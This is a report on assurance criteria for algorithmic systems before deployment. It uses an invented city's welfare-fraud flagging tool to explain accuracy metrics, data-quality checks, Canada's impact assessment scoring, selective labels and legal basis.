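# Assurance criteria for algorithmic systems before deployment

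## What assurance before deployment means

An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides, together with the people and procedures that act on its output. Police forces, border agencies, employers, schools and health services use such systems. Assurance before deployment means establishing whether a system is lawful, accurate, reliable, fair and worth using before an organisation depends on it. It also means giving the people who must decide whether to deploy the system evidence they can inspect.

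The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020), a human rights text addressed to governments, has a slightly narrower definition. It defines algorithmic systems as applications that carry out tasks such as sorting data, setting priorities, making recommendations and taking decisions. This covers both neural networks and if-then rules typed in by an official, but it leaves out the staff. They belong in the definition because an output does nothing until someone acts on it. The example used throughout this report is an invented city, with invented figures, that uses a software tool to flag welfare applications for investigation. The tool produces only a flag. The caseworkers and the rules they follow determine whether the flag leads to a short phone call or a frozen payment, and a check of the software alone would miss that difference.

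### Assurance and its neighbours

The word assurance comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses it to mean the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering numerical or descriptive data on how a system functions. Evaluating means judging what the data imply, for instance against a benchmark in a published standard. Communication ranges from an internal report to a public certificate. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), explains why communication matters. People may trust an untrustworthy system, which puts them at risk, or distrust a trustworthy one and lose its benefits. Evidence can correct either mistake only if it reaches them in a form they understand.

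Assurance is not a guarantee. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reserves a separate word, "ensurance", for guarantees. Dstl also insists that assessors look for evidence against the system by trying to make it misbehave, and assessors who find none have probably not looked hard enough.

Terms related to assurance are used loosely. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of methods by a British research body, found no common vocabulary. Even within the UK government, "testing" and "evaluation" are each defined in two ways. In the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO)'s *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), testing covers the whole system, including its interfaces and infrastructure, while evaluation covers the model inside it. For Dstl, a test checks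 one specific function against pass or fail criteria, and an evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), a framework for UK public bodies, keeps the split between system and model but adds a more useful distinction, in which testing generates evidence, evaluation interprets it in context, and assurance gives confidence based on both. In the invented city, running the tool on old applications and counting its mistakes is testing. Assessing what those mistakes would mean for applicants and the welfare budget is evaluation. Assurance is the whole effort that gives the city council grounds to rely on the tool or reject it.

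Dstl makes a related distinction between verification and validation. Engineers verify a system by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking it against what its users need. A tool can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, if the specification calls for finding applications that resemble past investigations, developers may meet it perfectly and still build a tool that finds the wrong people.

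An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria that ends in an opinion. The UK government's guidance lists two kinds: bias audits, which assess a system's inputs and outputs, and compliance audits, which assess adherence to internal policies and the law. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) criticises the use of "audit" for two different activities. One is comparing a system with an existing standard. The other is an open-ended investigation of how the system works and what harm it might do, which requires far more judgement.

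Impact assessment is open-ended work. The UK government defines it as anticipating the wider effects of a system on matters such as equality, human rights, data protection and the environment. The system's developer or user usually carries it out. CDEI calls the same exercise impact evaluation when it takes place after the system is in use. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that impact assessments tend to happen early in development and audits usually after a system is in use, though an audit can also happen before then.

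Certification is more formal. An independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has been tested and meets objective standards. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows, before a product goes on the market, that it meets the relevant requirements; it may include testing, inspection and certification. Accreditation confirms that the certifiers are competent. All of this requires a standard to certify against. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what standards systems and their assessors should meet. CDEI had already warned that a certificate based only on subjective judgement can create false confidence.

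An impact assessment of the welfare tool would cover how a needless investigation affects a family waiting for money. A test would count these investigations. An auditor would check whether the count is sound and meets the city's criteria, and a certifier could attest that the tool conforms to a published standard for such tools, if one existed. The UK government advises combining techniques because none is sufficient alone.

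### Five criteria and four numbers

A criterion is a property that the system must have. The five used here are an adaptation of principles from data governance:

- **Legality.** The law allows this organisation to use this system for this decision about these people.
- **Accuracy.** The output measures what its users take it to measure, and it is right often enough for the purpose.
- **Reliability.** The system goes on working when someone repeats the run, when conditions change and when an adversary attacks it.
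- **Fairness.** Neither the outcomes nor the errors fall unjustifiably on particular groups.
- **Value.** Using the system improves on what would happen without it, by enough to justify its costs.

Accuracy gets the most attention, partly because it is the easiest to express as a number, but an accurate system can still fail on any of the other criteria. *Four Conditions for Building Trusted AI Systems*, an article from the engineers' professional body IEEE, treats effectiveness as general fitness for purpose, which is broader than accuracy.

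The city receives 10,000 welfare applications a year, and 500 of them contain a serious error, whether accidental or deliberate. The tool flags 1,250 applications for investigation, and 300 of those contain a serious error.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 (true positives) | 950 (false positives) | 1,250 |
| Not flagged | 200 (false negatives) | 8,550 (true negatives) | 8,750 |
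| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A true positive is a flagged application that contains a serious error, and a false positive is a flagged application that does not. A false negative is an unflagged application that contains a serious error. Three rates can be calculated from the table, each with a different denominator.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 300 of 500, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 300 of 1,250, or 24%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that the system wrongly flags, here 950 of 9,500, or 10%.

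People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. Here the false-positive rate is 10%, but 76% of the flags are wrong, because applications without a serious error outnumber the others by nineteen to one. The tool wrongly flags 950 of them and correctly flags 300 applications that do contain a serious error. The false-positive rate matters to an applicant who has made no error, because it is their risk of an undeserved investigation. A caseworker reviewing a flagged file needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct, in this case 24%.

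The tool also needs to be judged against a comparator, which is what would be done without it. In this city, caseworkers already use their own judgement to choose which applications to investigate. They investigate 1,250 a year and catch 250 of the 500 errors, so their sensitivity is 50%, their precision 20% and their false-positive rate about 10.5%. With the same number of investigations, the tool finds 50 more errors and puts 50 fewer people through an unnecessary investigation.

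### From intended use to decision

Getting from a word such as "accurate" to a decision to deploy takes the same sequence of steps for every criterion: intended use, criterion, measure, threshold, test, evidence, and decision.

The intended use specifies the decision, the population and the setting. The tool's intended use is to choose which new applications in this city a caseworker should investigate. It does not include declaring anyone a fraudster or re-checking people who already receive benefits. The EU AI Act's *Recital 74*, part of the preamble to the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, calls for high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness "in light of their intended purpose". If the city later uses the tool on existing claimants, the old evidence does not apply, because the population has changed.

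The next step is to set the criterion, here accuracy, and then choose a measure for it. The city has chosen sensitivity. That choice involves a judgement about whose interests count, since sensitivity reflects missed errors but does not count people whom the tool flags needlessly. A tool could reach 100% sensitivity by flagging all 10,000 applications, but the measure is informative in this case because the tool and the caseworkers each get 1,250 investigations.

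A threshold is the value of the measure that counts as passing. The city has required in advance that sensitivity exceed 50% with 95% confidence. The confidence requirement is needed because any test covers a limited number of applications, and a mediocre tool can score well by luck. A tool that finds only half of all errors overall might well find 60% of them in a small batch. Requiring 95% confidence means using a procedure that would pass such a tool at most one time in twenty. Whether a score of 60% is enough to pass therefore depends on how many erroneous applications the test contained.

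The test applies the tool to applications whose true status someone has established independently. The resulting evidence consists of the counts, the uncertainty around them, and a record of how the testers chose the applications and what went wrong. The last step is to decide whether to deploy, restrict or refuse the tool. In Boban's framework, testers similarly end by recommending whether to proceed, proceed on conditions or rework the system first.

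Criteria that are hard to express as numbers can sometimes be measured by an observable fact, such as whether a statute authorises the city to use a given data source. CDEI cautions against inventing an objective measure for something that is fundamentally a matter of judgement, such as what fairness requires in every setting. The city can still decide beforehand who will make the judgement and which questions they must answer.

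Accountants have long used a similar structure for assurance engagements, and CDEI lists its five elements: a relationship between three parties, an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. The three parties are the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it and the user who relies on the result. For the tool, these could be the supplier, an outside assessor and the city council. CDEI holds that when an assessment is open to dispute, the user must set the criteria or at least agree to them. If the supplier set the pass mark for its own product, the assessment would only show the council whether the tool met the supplier's standard, which may differ from the council's.

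### Fixing the pass mark first

Suppose the city had run the test first and argued about the threshold afterwards. The supplier could say that the tool finds 60% of serious errors. An opponent could reply that 76% of the people it flags have made no serious error. Both statements are true of the same 10,000 applications, and each side could propose a measure and a pass mark that gave the result it wanted.

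The comparator is just as easy to manipulate. If the city picked 1,250 applications at random, it would expect to catch about 63 errors. The tool catches almost five times as many, but only a fifth more than the caseworkers. Only the comparison with caseworkers bears on the city's choice, because the city would not otherwise select applications at random. Once the results are in, though, it is tempting to quote the comparison with random selection.

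The AI Act makes this precaution a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Its Article 9, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before a system goes on the market or into service. In Boban's account, the team writes down target values at the design stage, such as the required precision or the maximum acceptable error rate, and later tests the system against them.

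A supplier who knows the test in advance can design its system to pass it. CDEI gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to display false emissions figures during tests. The city can publish its threshold but withhold the test applications from the supplier.

The usual view is that higher stakes should require more evidence. Dstl breaks the stakes down into the likelihood of failure, its consequences, and exposure, meaning how widely and for how long people will use the system. More assurance takes more evidence and costs more, so a few systems used briefly may need less of it than a passenger aircraft that flies for decades. Boban contrasts an assistant that corrects typing errors with a system that diagnoses illness, and includes systems that make legal determinations about individuals among those that need exhaustive testing. The welfare tool is much closer to the diagnostic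 system than to the typing assistant. It does not decide anyone's entitlement, which lowers the consequences of a single mistake, but it would screen every applicant in the city, year after year, and many of them could not easily afford a delayed payment.

### Why check before adoption, and what early checks miss

The first reason to check early is scale. The Council of Europe notes that most algorithmic systems inevitably make errors because they rely on statistical models, and that the more people the systems reach, the more people those errors affect. A flaw in the tool affects all 10,000 applications, whereas a careless caseworker affects only the files on one desk. If nine more cities of the same size adopted the tool and got the same results, needless investigations would rise from 950 to 9,500 a year. Applicants for a public benefit usually cannot go elsewhere, and the Council of Europe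 treats the lack of any way to opt out as a source of heightened risk.

Adoption is also hard to undo. Switching the tool off does not undo the harm to a household that missed its rent during an investigation. Boban warns that automation can erode the human skills on which manual recovery depends. A city whose caseworkers have stopped choosing files may be unable to return to its old method, and it can no longer measure that method to compare it with the tool. The Council of Europe asks governments to refuse systems whose deployment carries high risks of irreversible damage.

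Checks before deployment can miss some of a system's effects, however. According to the Council of Europe, even designers and operators are likely to be uncertain about a system's direct and indirect effects. Some of those effects arise because the system alters what it measures. In the IEEE article's example, police sent to an area where software predicts crime may find more of it simply because they are there. The welfare tool could have a similar effect. If caseworkers investigate only flagged applications, the city will learn about errors only in those applications, and a later version trained on those records would miss the same kinds of error. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that risks can appear when the context changes, even if a system operates as intended. New benefit rules, for example, could produce kinds of error that no past application contains.

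A trial on live cases tests a system under conditions closer to those it will face once deployed. The Municipality of Amsterdam ran such a trial of Smart Check, a real counterpart of the invented tool. The city's public register of algorithms described Smart Check as a model with 15 data points, trained on historical data, that labelled applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not; an employee then checked the label. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 to determine whether this way of working was better for citizens. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that the city had gone to great lengths beforehand to design a fair system and was confident it had done so. On live applications, according to the Pulitzer Center, the city found that the system was still not fair and effective. It discovered this before adopting Smart Check as standard practice. A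 trial that short could not have revealed slower changes, such as applicants gradually learning which answers attract a flag.

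## What data governance lends to the checking of algorithms

Data governance is the system of policies, people and procedures through which an organisation controls the definition, production and use of its data. It predates the checking of algorithms, and assessors have borrowed many of their tools from it: lists of quality characteristics, impact assessments, standard documentation, records of where data came from and limits on what it may be used for. These tools only partly meet the needs of assurance, because their designers meant them to describe and protect data, and assurance must also cover what happens to people when staff act on a system's output.

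### The five V's

The best-known idea borrowed from data governance is a list of words beginning with V. In *Deja VVVu*, Laney (2012) reprinted his research note of February 2001, which introduced volume, velocity and variety. He wrote the note as an analyst at Meta Group, for companies whose databases could not keep up with online commerce. Volume was the quantity of data, which could grow up to tenfold for a single transaction. Velocity was the pace at which data arrived and systems had to use them. Variety was the mixture of incompatible formats, structures and meanings, which Laney expected to be the greatest barrier to effective data management over the next few years.

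Other writers added value and then veracity. *Quality Factors in Big Data and Big Data Analytics* (Clarke, 2014) traces veracity to a 2012 publication. Laney accepted that both were important but objected to including them in the definition of big data. The *Big Data Interoperability Framework* (2019), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for an engineering reason. Volume, velocity, variety and variability force an organisation to spread its processing over many machines. Veracity and value matter to the analysis but do not affect how the system is built.

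*Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven, 2022) applies all five words to what it calls "big algo". A longer version, *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024), keeps the list and adds regulatory compliance to veracity.

| | Applied to data | Applied to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Quantity of data | Billions of algorithms |
| Velocity | Speed of arrival and processing | Real-time decisions with little human intervention |
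| Variety | Differing formats, structures and meanings | Uses ranging from vehicles to medicine and employment |
| Veracity | Accuracy of the data | Reliability, legality, fairness, accuracy, regulatory compliance |
| Value | Gain from analysing the data | New services, revenue, cost savings |

Some items on the list work better as criteria than others. No system can pass or fail on volume, velocity or variety, because there is no correct number of applications to process and no correct speed. These properties describe a system's scale and exposure, so they help determine how much checking it needs. If the welfare tool flags applications on arrival, staff have less time to notice a fault before it affects anyone, and each benefit the city adds to the tool's scope is another setting to test it in.

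Veracity has the opposite problem, since it combines properties that need separate tests. For example, reading statutes can establish legality but not accuracy. Improving one property may also worsen another; Koshiyama and colleagues note that reducing bias may lower accuracy. A single rating for veracity would hide these differences and trade-offs.

The analogy with data also fails in how much individual errors matter. NIST observes that a few bad entries can have little effect on the totals in a large dataset used to follow a trend. A wrong income figure on one welfare application will hardly change the city's average, but it may cause the tool to flag that household.

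NIST also separates veracity from validity, which is the suitability of data for their intended use. Yesterday's share prices may be accurate but useless to someone trading today. The five V's do not include validity, which is a serious omission for algorithms because a tool that accurately predicts past investigations may still be the wrong tool for finding errors.

A value test has to specify whose gain it counts, because revenue and cost savings benefit whoever sells or runs the system. NIST defines value as gain to an organisation or an individual, and adds that there is no standard way to calculate it. The supplier of the welfare tool gains from each sale and the city may save staff time, but an applicant gains only if fewer people are investigated needlessly.

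### From data quality to system quality

Data specialists have more precise criteria than the V's. ISO/IEC 25012, an international standard, defines data quality as the degree to which data satisfy stated and implied needs under specified conditions. Clarke's shorter definition is fitness for purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, separates the qualities of individual records from those of whole datasets. A record should be accurate, complete, current, consistent and credible, and should comply with the applicable rules. A dataset should also be representative, balanced and free from bias. The newer ISO/IEC 5259 series, written for analytics and machine learning, adds measures for these dataset-level qualities.

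Representativeness and balance can conflict. In a representative sample of the city's applications, 5% contain serious errors. A balanced sample contains as many applications with errors as without, which helps in training a model to recognise errors but would overstate the tool's precision in testing. Among 500 applications with errors and 500 without, the tool would correctly flag 300 and wrongly flag 50, so its precision would appear to be 86%. On the city's real mix of applications, it is 24%. Neither dataset is defective, so a check of data quality alone would approve both.

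The system itself has a separate quality model, ISO/IEC 25059, which extends an older standard for ordinary software. According to CEN-CENELEC, the model adds five software product qualities: functional adaptability, user controllability, transparency, robustness and intervenability. Intervenability means that an operator can step in before harm occurs. The model also covers quality in use, including the mitigation of societal and ethical risks.

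Assessors can check a system by the same method they use for data, naming a characteristic, attaching a measure to it and setting the required level, but they have to look in a different place. An analyst can find missing dates of birth by inspecting a dataset, but no dataset shows whether a caseworker can overrule a flag, or would dare to. The welfare tool needs clean data, but having them is not evidence that it works. CEN-CENELEC accordingly treats the data models and the system model as complementary.

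### Impact assessments and the Canadian score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart require an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before risky processing of personal data. The organisation describes the processing, forecasts the risks to people and plans how to reduce them. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that impact assessments for AI build on this practice. Most share five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning mitigation, monitoring, and communicating the results.

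The data protection assessment's early timing and written record transfer well to checking algorithms, but its scope is too narrow. In Koshiyama and colleagues' grid of five development stages and four kinds of risk, it fills only the cell for privacy at the first stage. The welfare tool could handle every applicant's data properly and still send investigators to the wrong homes. An algorithmic impact assessment therefore begins with the decision and its effects on income, health or equality. The EU AI Act requires public bodies that use certain high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment, which starts from legal rights. For the welfare tool, those rights would include non-discrimination and the right to challenge a decision.

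The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a scored questionnaire that federal departments must complete under the country's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, once at the start of design and again before the system goes into production. They must then publish the result. In the May 2026 version, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points in total, and 41 questions about mitigation are worth up to 77. The weights still reflect the questionnaire's origins in data governance. Questions about data account for up to 55 risk points, slightly more than the 52 for the impact on people and far more than the 15 for the algorithm.

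The department adds up its risk points to get a raw score. If its mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the available points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, falls into one of four levels. Level I (up to 25%) means little or no impact, Level II (26% to 50%) moderate, Level III (51% to 75%) high, and Level IV very high. The level determines which safeguards the directive requires.

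Because mitigation has a single cut-off, one point can change a project's level. A project with 48 risk points, or 28% of the maximum, is in Level II. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, it passes the 80% mark, and the project's score drops to 40.8 points, or 24%, which moves it to Level I. With 61 points, it gets no reduction. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the requirement for peer review begins at Level II, so a department's own answers about its safeguards can remove the obligation to have someone else examine the system.

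The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a form completed on an older version of the questionnaire, records a project at the low end of the scale. The project had a raw score of 30 and was rated Level I. It needed no peer review and no notice to the people affected, and it could make decisions without direct human involvement, but the department still had to publish a meaningful explanation of common results.

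The welfare tool belongs to a city, so the directive would not bind it. A federal equivalent would probably be covered, since the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of a relevant decision. The form's questions, reproduced in the government's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), go well beyond data protection. A department must give its current level of performance, say whether it considered alternatives without automation, and describe the consequences of not deploying. The city's answers would make the caseworkers' existing 50% sensitivity the baseline for comparison. One of the mitigation questions still covers a privacy assessment.

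Other questions are too coarse for a test. One allows only a single rating for the impact of "being wrongfully included or overlooked". In the city, wrongful inclusion leads to 950 needless investigations, while each of the 200 overlooked applications results in money paid out in error or a household getting less than it is due. These harms fall on different people, and the city may weigh them differently. Another question is whether the department has assessed performance for different groups of clients. A department that answers yes must report and justify any differences, but the form sets no limit on how large they may be.

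Departments that do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because it denies credit for a safeguard that nobody can confirm, but for risk questions it treats ignorance as low risk. For example, a team that does not know how long the effects of a frozen payment last would be scored as if the effects were brief. A few questions, including one on whether the data represent the clients, allow "unsure" and require an explanation.

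The numbers also rest on judgement. According to *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), a report by the research group World Privacy Forum, Canada's Treasury Board set the points for each question by deciding how much it mattered relative to the others. The responsible team calls the process a work in progress and has revised the scoring, the report adds. It also matters who answers the questions. In Canada the project team rates its own risks, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute describes a process in England's National Health Service in which a panel of patients, doctors and nurses takes part.

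The score is best understood as a more careful version of volume, velocity and variety, used to set how much checking a system needs. A system can still be approved at Level IV, and a Level I score is not evidence that a system works.

### Datasheets, version records and purpose

Standard documentation for datasets came before standard documentation for models. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, modelled on those for electronic components, in which whoever releases a dataset states why and how they collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned it and which uses suit it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards as a similar record for trained models, covering the intended use, the test data and the results for different groups. System cards, a looser format that AI developers use, also describe the software and safeguards around a model.

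A supplier's datasheet remains true wherever the dataset is used, but the results on a model card hold only for conditions like those of the test. A card for the welfare tool might report its performance on another city's applications, under other benefit rules, and it could not describe what this city's caseworkers do with a flag. The city would need its own card, covering the software and the procedures around it. Datasheets and model cards also depend on the candour of the people who write them, so an auditor should treat a card as a set of claims to check.

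Data lineage is the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. CEN-CENELEC defines a provenance record as one that follows a piece of data from its origin through its successive owners or custodians. NIST stresses the importance of this history when people reuse data for a new purpose, because they need it to interpret the data correctly. For algorithms, the equivalent is a record of versions. The Government of Canada asks whether the audit trail identifies the exact version behind each decision, and whether staff log changes to the model and each time someone overrides it.

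Data lineage records can be used to trace an income figure from a payslip to a database, but not through training, when a model adjusts its internal numbers to thousands of records at once. Clarke wrote in 2014 that neural networks compare a new case with accumulated evidence and that their decision criteria are not open to view. A version record can show which tool flagged an application, but not why the tool flagged it.

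Data governance ties test evidence to the system tested, provided that it covers the whole system. If the city lowers the tool's cut-off so that it flags 1,500 applications instead of 1,250, the model file stays the same, but the sensitivity and the false-positive rate may both change. A new instruction telling caseworkers to freeze payments on every flagged file would also change the system without changing the model file. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new impact assessment after a significant modification. A city could apply the same rule to its test results and list in advance the changes that count as significant.

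Purpose limitation is the oldest of the ideas borrowed from data governance. Clarke cites principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 1980, under which organisations should use data only for the purposes specified or for compatible ones. Intended use has the same form, since someone writes down the purpose beforehand and later users must stay within it. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest that designers publish a statement of what an algorithm is supposed to do, so that others can judge whether it did.

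However, the two limits protect against different things. Purpose limitation restricts what an organisation may do with data, while intended use defines which uses of a tool the organisation's evidence covers. The city might have the legal right to run the tool on existing claimants but no evidence that it works on them, or it might have excellent test results for a use that the law forbids. It therefore has to pass both checks.

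### Checks on the data before any test

Before measuring the tool's performance, the city should examine the old applications on which the supplier will train and test it. The first step is to establish who collected each field, when, for what purpose and under which rules, because the answers affect every later check. Clarke warns that the most dangerous fields are the familiar ones, such as spouse, child and income, because different laws define them in subtly different ways. He reports a high percentage of errors in government programmes that match records from several agencies. If the tax office and the welfare office define income differently, a household that reported correctly to both may look as if it had deceived one of them.

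Coverage is how well the files match the population the system is intended for, here everyone who makes a new application in this city. The check compares the two by type of benefit, household, language and period. Having every file in the archive does not guarantee coverage. NIST points out that even a complete dataset represents only the people whose behaviour produced it, as social media data represent only the users of social media. Koshiyama and colleagues add that records for a minority group may be far fewer or less informative.

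A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, in this case whether an application contained a serious error. Caseworkers decide the labels, and they may disagree on what counts as serious. The city can have two experienced staff review a sample of closed files, without seeing each other's answers or the original label, and count how often they agree. If they disagree on one file in five, some of the tool's apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the labels. The city should also correct any label that an appeal has overturned.

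Missing values need interpretation before anyone fills them in. Clarke distinguishes between fields that do not apply, fields that nobody collected and fields whose emptiness carries meaning. A blank under "employer" might mean that the applicant has no job, is self-employed or skipped the question, and software that gives every blank the same code erases these differences. Whether a field is blank can also reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict. For example, if investigators request bank statements and enter the balances in the file, a model trained on the finished records could learn to associate a completed balance field with a serious error. But that field is empty for every new application when the tool assesses it. Evaluators can check for this problem by rebuilding each file as it stood on the day of application.

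A model can fit the peculiarities of its training data and then fail on new cases, so testers keep separate data for the test. Overlap between the two sets makes the model look better than it is. In the city's case, the same household may apply several times with nearly identical details, so removing duplicate files is not enough. All of a household's applications should go in the same set. The test set should also come from a later period than the training set, since the city will use the tool on future applications.

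### The files that nobody investigated

A dataset could pass all these checks and still lack the labels that matter most. The city learns whether an application contains a serious error only when a caseworker investigates it. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) defines as a selection bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. In the standard example, bail, a court can observe whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge has released that defendant.

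The problem is widespread. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists instances in medical testing, hiring, credit, content moderation and financial auditing. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes a case close to the welfare tool, in which child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose to investigate.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the recorded outcome as Y = Z × Y*. Y* is the true status of an application, 1 if it contains a serious error and 0 if it does not. Z is 1 if the outcome is observable, which in this case means that someone investigated, and 0 otherwise. A recorded 0 can therefore mean that a caseworker looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked. The two cases are indistinguishable unless the database also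 stores Z.

The city's caseworkers investigated 1,250 applications and found 250 serious errors. The other 250 errors are in the 8,750 applications they did not investigate. Suppose the supplier runs the tool on the same 10,000 applications and it flags 1,250. Caseworkers had investigated 600 of these, including 200 of the 250 in which they found errors. A tool trained on the caseworkers' past findings could easily agree with them this closely. Caseworkers had not investigated the other 650 flagged applications, and 100 of those contain errors that nobody has found.

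| | Investigated files only | Uninvestigated files counted as error-free | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Precision | 33% | 16% | 24% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 10.8% | 10% |

An evaluation on the investigated files alone overstates the tool's sensitivity, because it leaves out the errors that caseworkers missed, of which the tool finds only 40%. Counting uninvestigated files as error-free treats 100 of the tool's correct flags as false alarms. It also makes caseworkers appear to have caught every error, because the only errors on record are the ones they caught. The tool would then seem worse than the caseworkers on both sensitivity and precision, although it is better on both.

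Without further assumptions, the tool's sensitivity could lie anywhere from about 2% to 94%, so the records cannot show whether it exceeds 50%. The range is this wide because all or none of the 650 flagged but uninvestigated files might contain errors, and the same is true of the 8,100 files that neither the tool nor the caseworkers selected. Liu and colleagues warn that, for this reason, assessments of whether a system reaches the "appropriate" accuracy the EU AI Act requires may be wrong. The required documentation may omit the outcomes that matter most for policy.

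Statistical methods can narrow the range, but they require an assumption. If caseworkers investigated one in four files of a certain kind, an analyst can count each investigated file four times, so that it also represents the three that nobody opened. Liu and colleagues use a refined form of this weighting. It works only if, among files with the same recorded details, the choice to investigate was unrelated to whether the file contained an error. A caseworker who acts on a hesitant answer over the telephone breaks that condition, because the hesitation is not in the file. Every kind of file must also have had some chance of investigation, because if caseworkers never open applications from pensioners, the analyst has no such files to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. They propose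 filling some of the gaps using cases on which experts decide consistently. In the city, this would mean trusting that the files caseworkers reliably pass over are sound.

Liu and colleagues show that, for particular measures of accuracy and fairness, an analyst can sometimes prove that an existing algorithm is inferior without assuming anything about the missing labels. The analyst can then construct an alternative that is more accurate for both of the groups compared and no less fair. Such a proof could give the city grounds to reject a tool or ask for a better one, but the city would not learn from it how many errors the tool finds.

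The direct remedy is to collect the missing labels. The city could draw 1,000 new applications at random and have staff examine all of them, including those that neither the tool nor the caseworkers would have chosen. It should record beforehand which applications each would have chosen, so that both can be judged on the same sample. About 50 of the 1,000 would contain a serious error. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes such representative samples as rare in practice. One reason is that about 950 people whose applications contain no serious error would be examined for the sake of the test. A larger sample would give a more reliable answer but burden more of these people. The city can reduce the burden by checking documents it already holds before it contacts anyone, and by continuing payments during the checks.

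## Legality: may the system be used for this decision

Legality is the first criterion to check because good results on the other four cannot make up for failing it. If the law does not let the city use a tool to choose whom to investigate, applicants could challenge every investigation that follows, even if the tool finds 50 more errors than the caseworkers. The check also takes little work because lawyers can do most of it with documents, whereas a sound accuracy test requires examining a random sample of applications.

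| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the law prohibit the practice? | A written comparison of the intended use with the list of banned practices |
| Does the law authorise the decision and the use of the data? | The provision behind each step and each data field |
| Does the software apply the rule that the law lays down? | Invented files with known correct outcomes, and a trace from each coded rule to its legal source |
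| If the decision is solely automated, does the law allow that? | The written procedure, and records of what staff do with the output |
| Can the organisation give reasons, and can people contest the decision? | Explanations checked against the model, and a working appeal route |
| Does the system discriminate unlawfully? | The list of inputs, results by group, and a justification for any differences |

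If the law prohibits the practice, or does not authorise the decision and the use of the data, the project ends unless the city changes the intended use or the legislature changes the law. The later questions depend more on design, and some need test results. European human rights law, for example, allows a public body to interfere with private life only in proportion to a legitimate aim, and a tool that finds no errors cannot justify any interference. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that a benefit which depends on an inference should count towards proportionality only as far as evidence supports the inference. The city therefore has to assess legality first, and again once it has the test results.

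### Prohibited practices and legal basis

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that the EU AI Act bans, and two of them are close to what the welfare tool does. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud from apparently unrelated matters, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. The other banned practice is predicting that an individual will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The city's tool looks for accidental or deliberate errors in an application, so it probably falls outside both bans. This would be less certain if the supplier added social media data or the city began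 to treat the flag as a prediction of fraud.

A use that the law does not ban still needs a legal basis, and a statute is not always enough. Dutch legislation authorised SyRI, a system that linked personal data from several public bodies to detect possible benefit, tax and labour fraud. Like the welfare tool, it only flagged people for human investigators. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. However, the government disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, and it did not routinely tell people that the system had processed their data, so they could not check or contest the result.

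In *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Cardiff resident Ed Bridges challenged two police deployments of live facial recognition, which compared faces in public places with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in August 2020 that the legal framework gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient, because the force had wrongly assumed that it was complying with Article 8. The court rejected the argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, so a use can be proportionate and still be unlawful.

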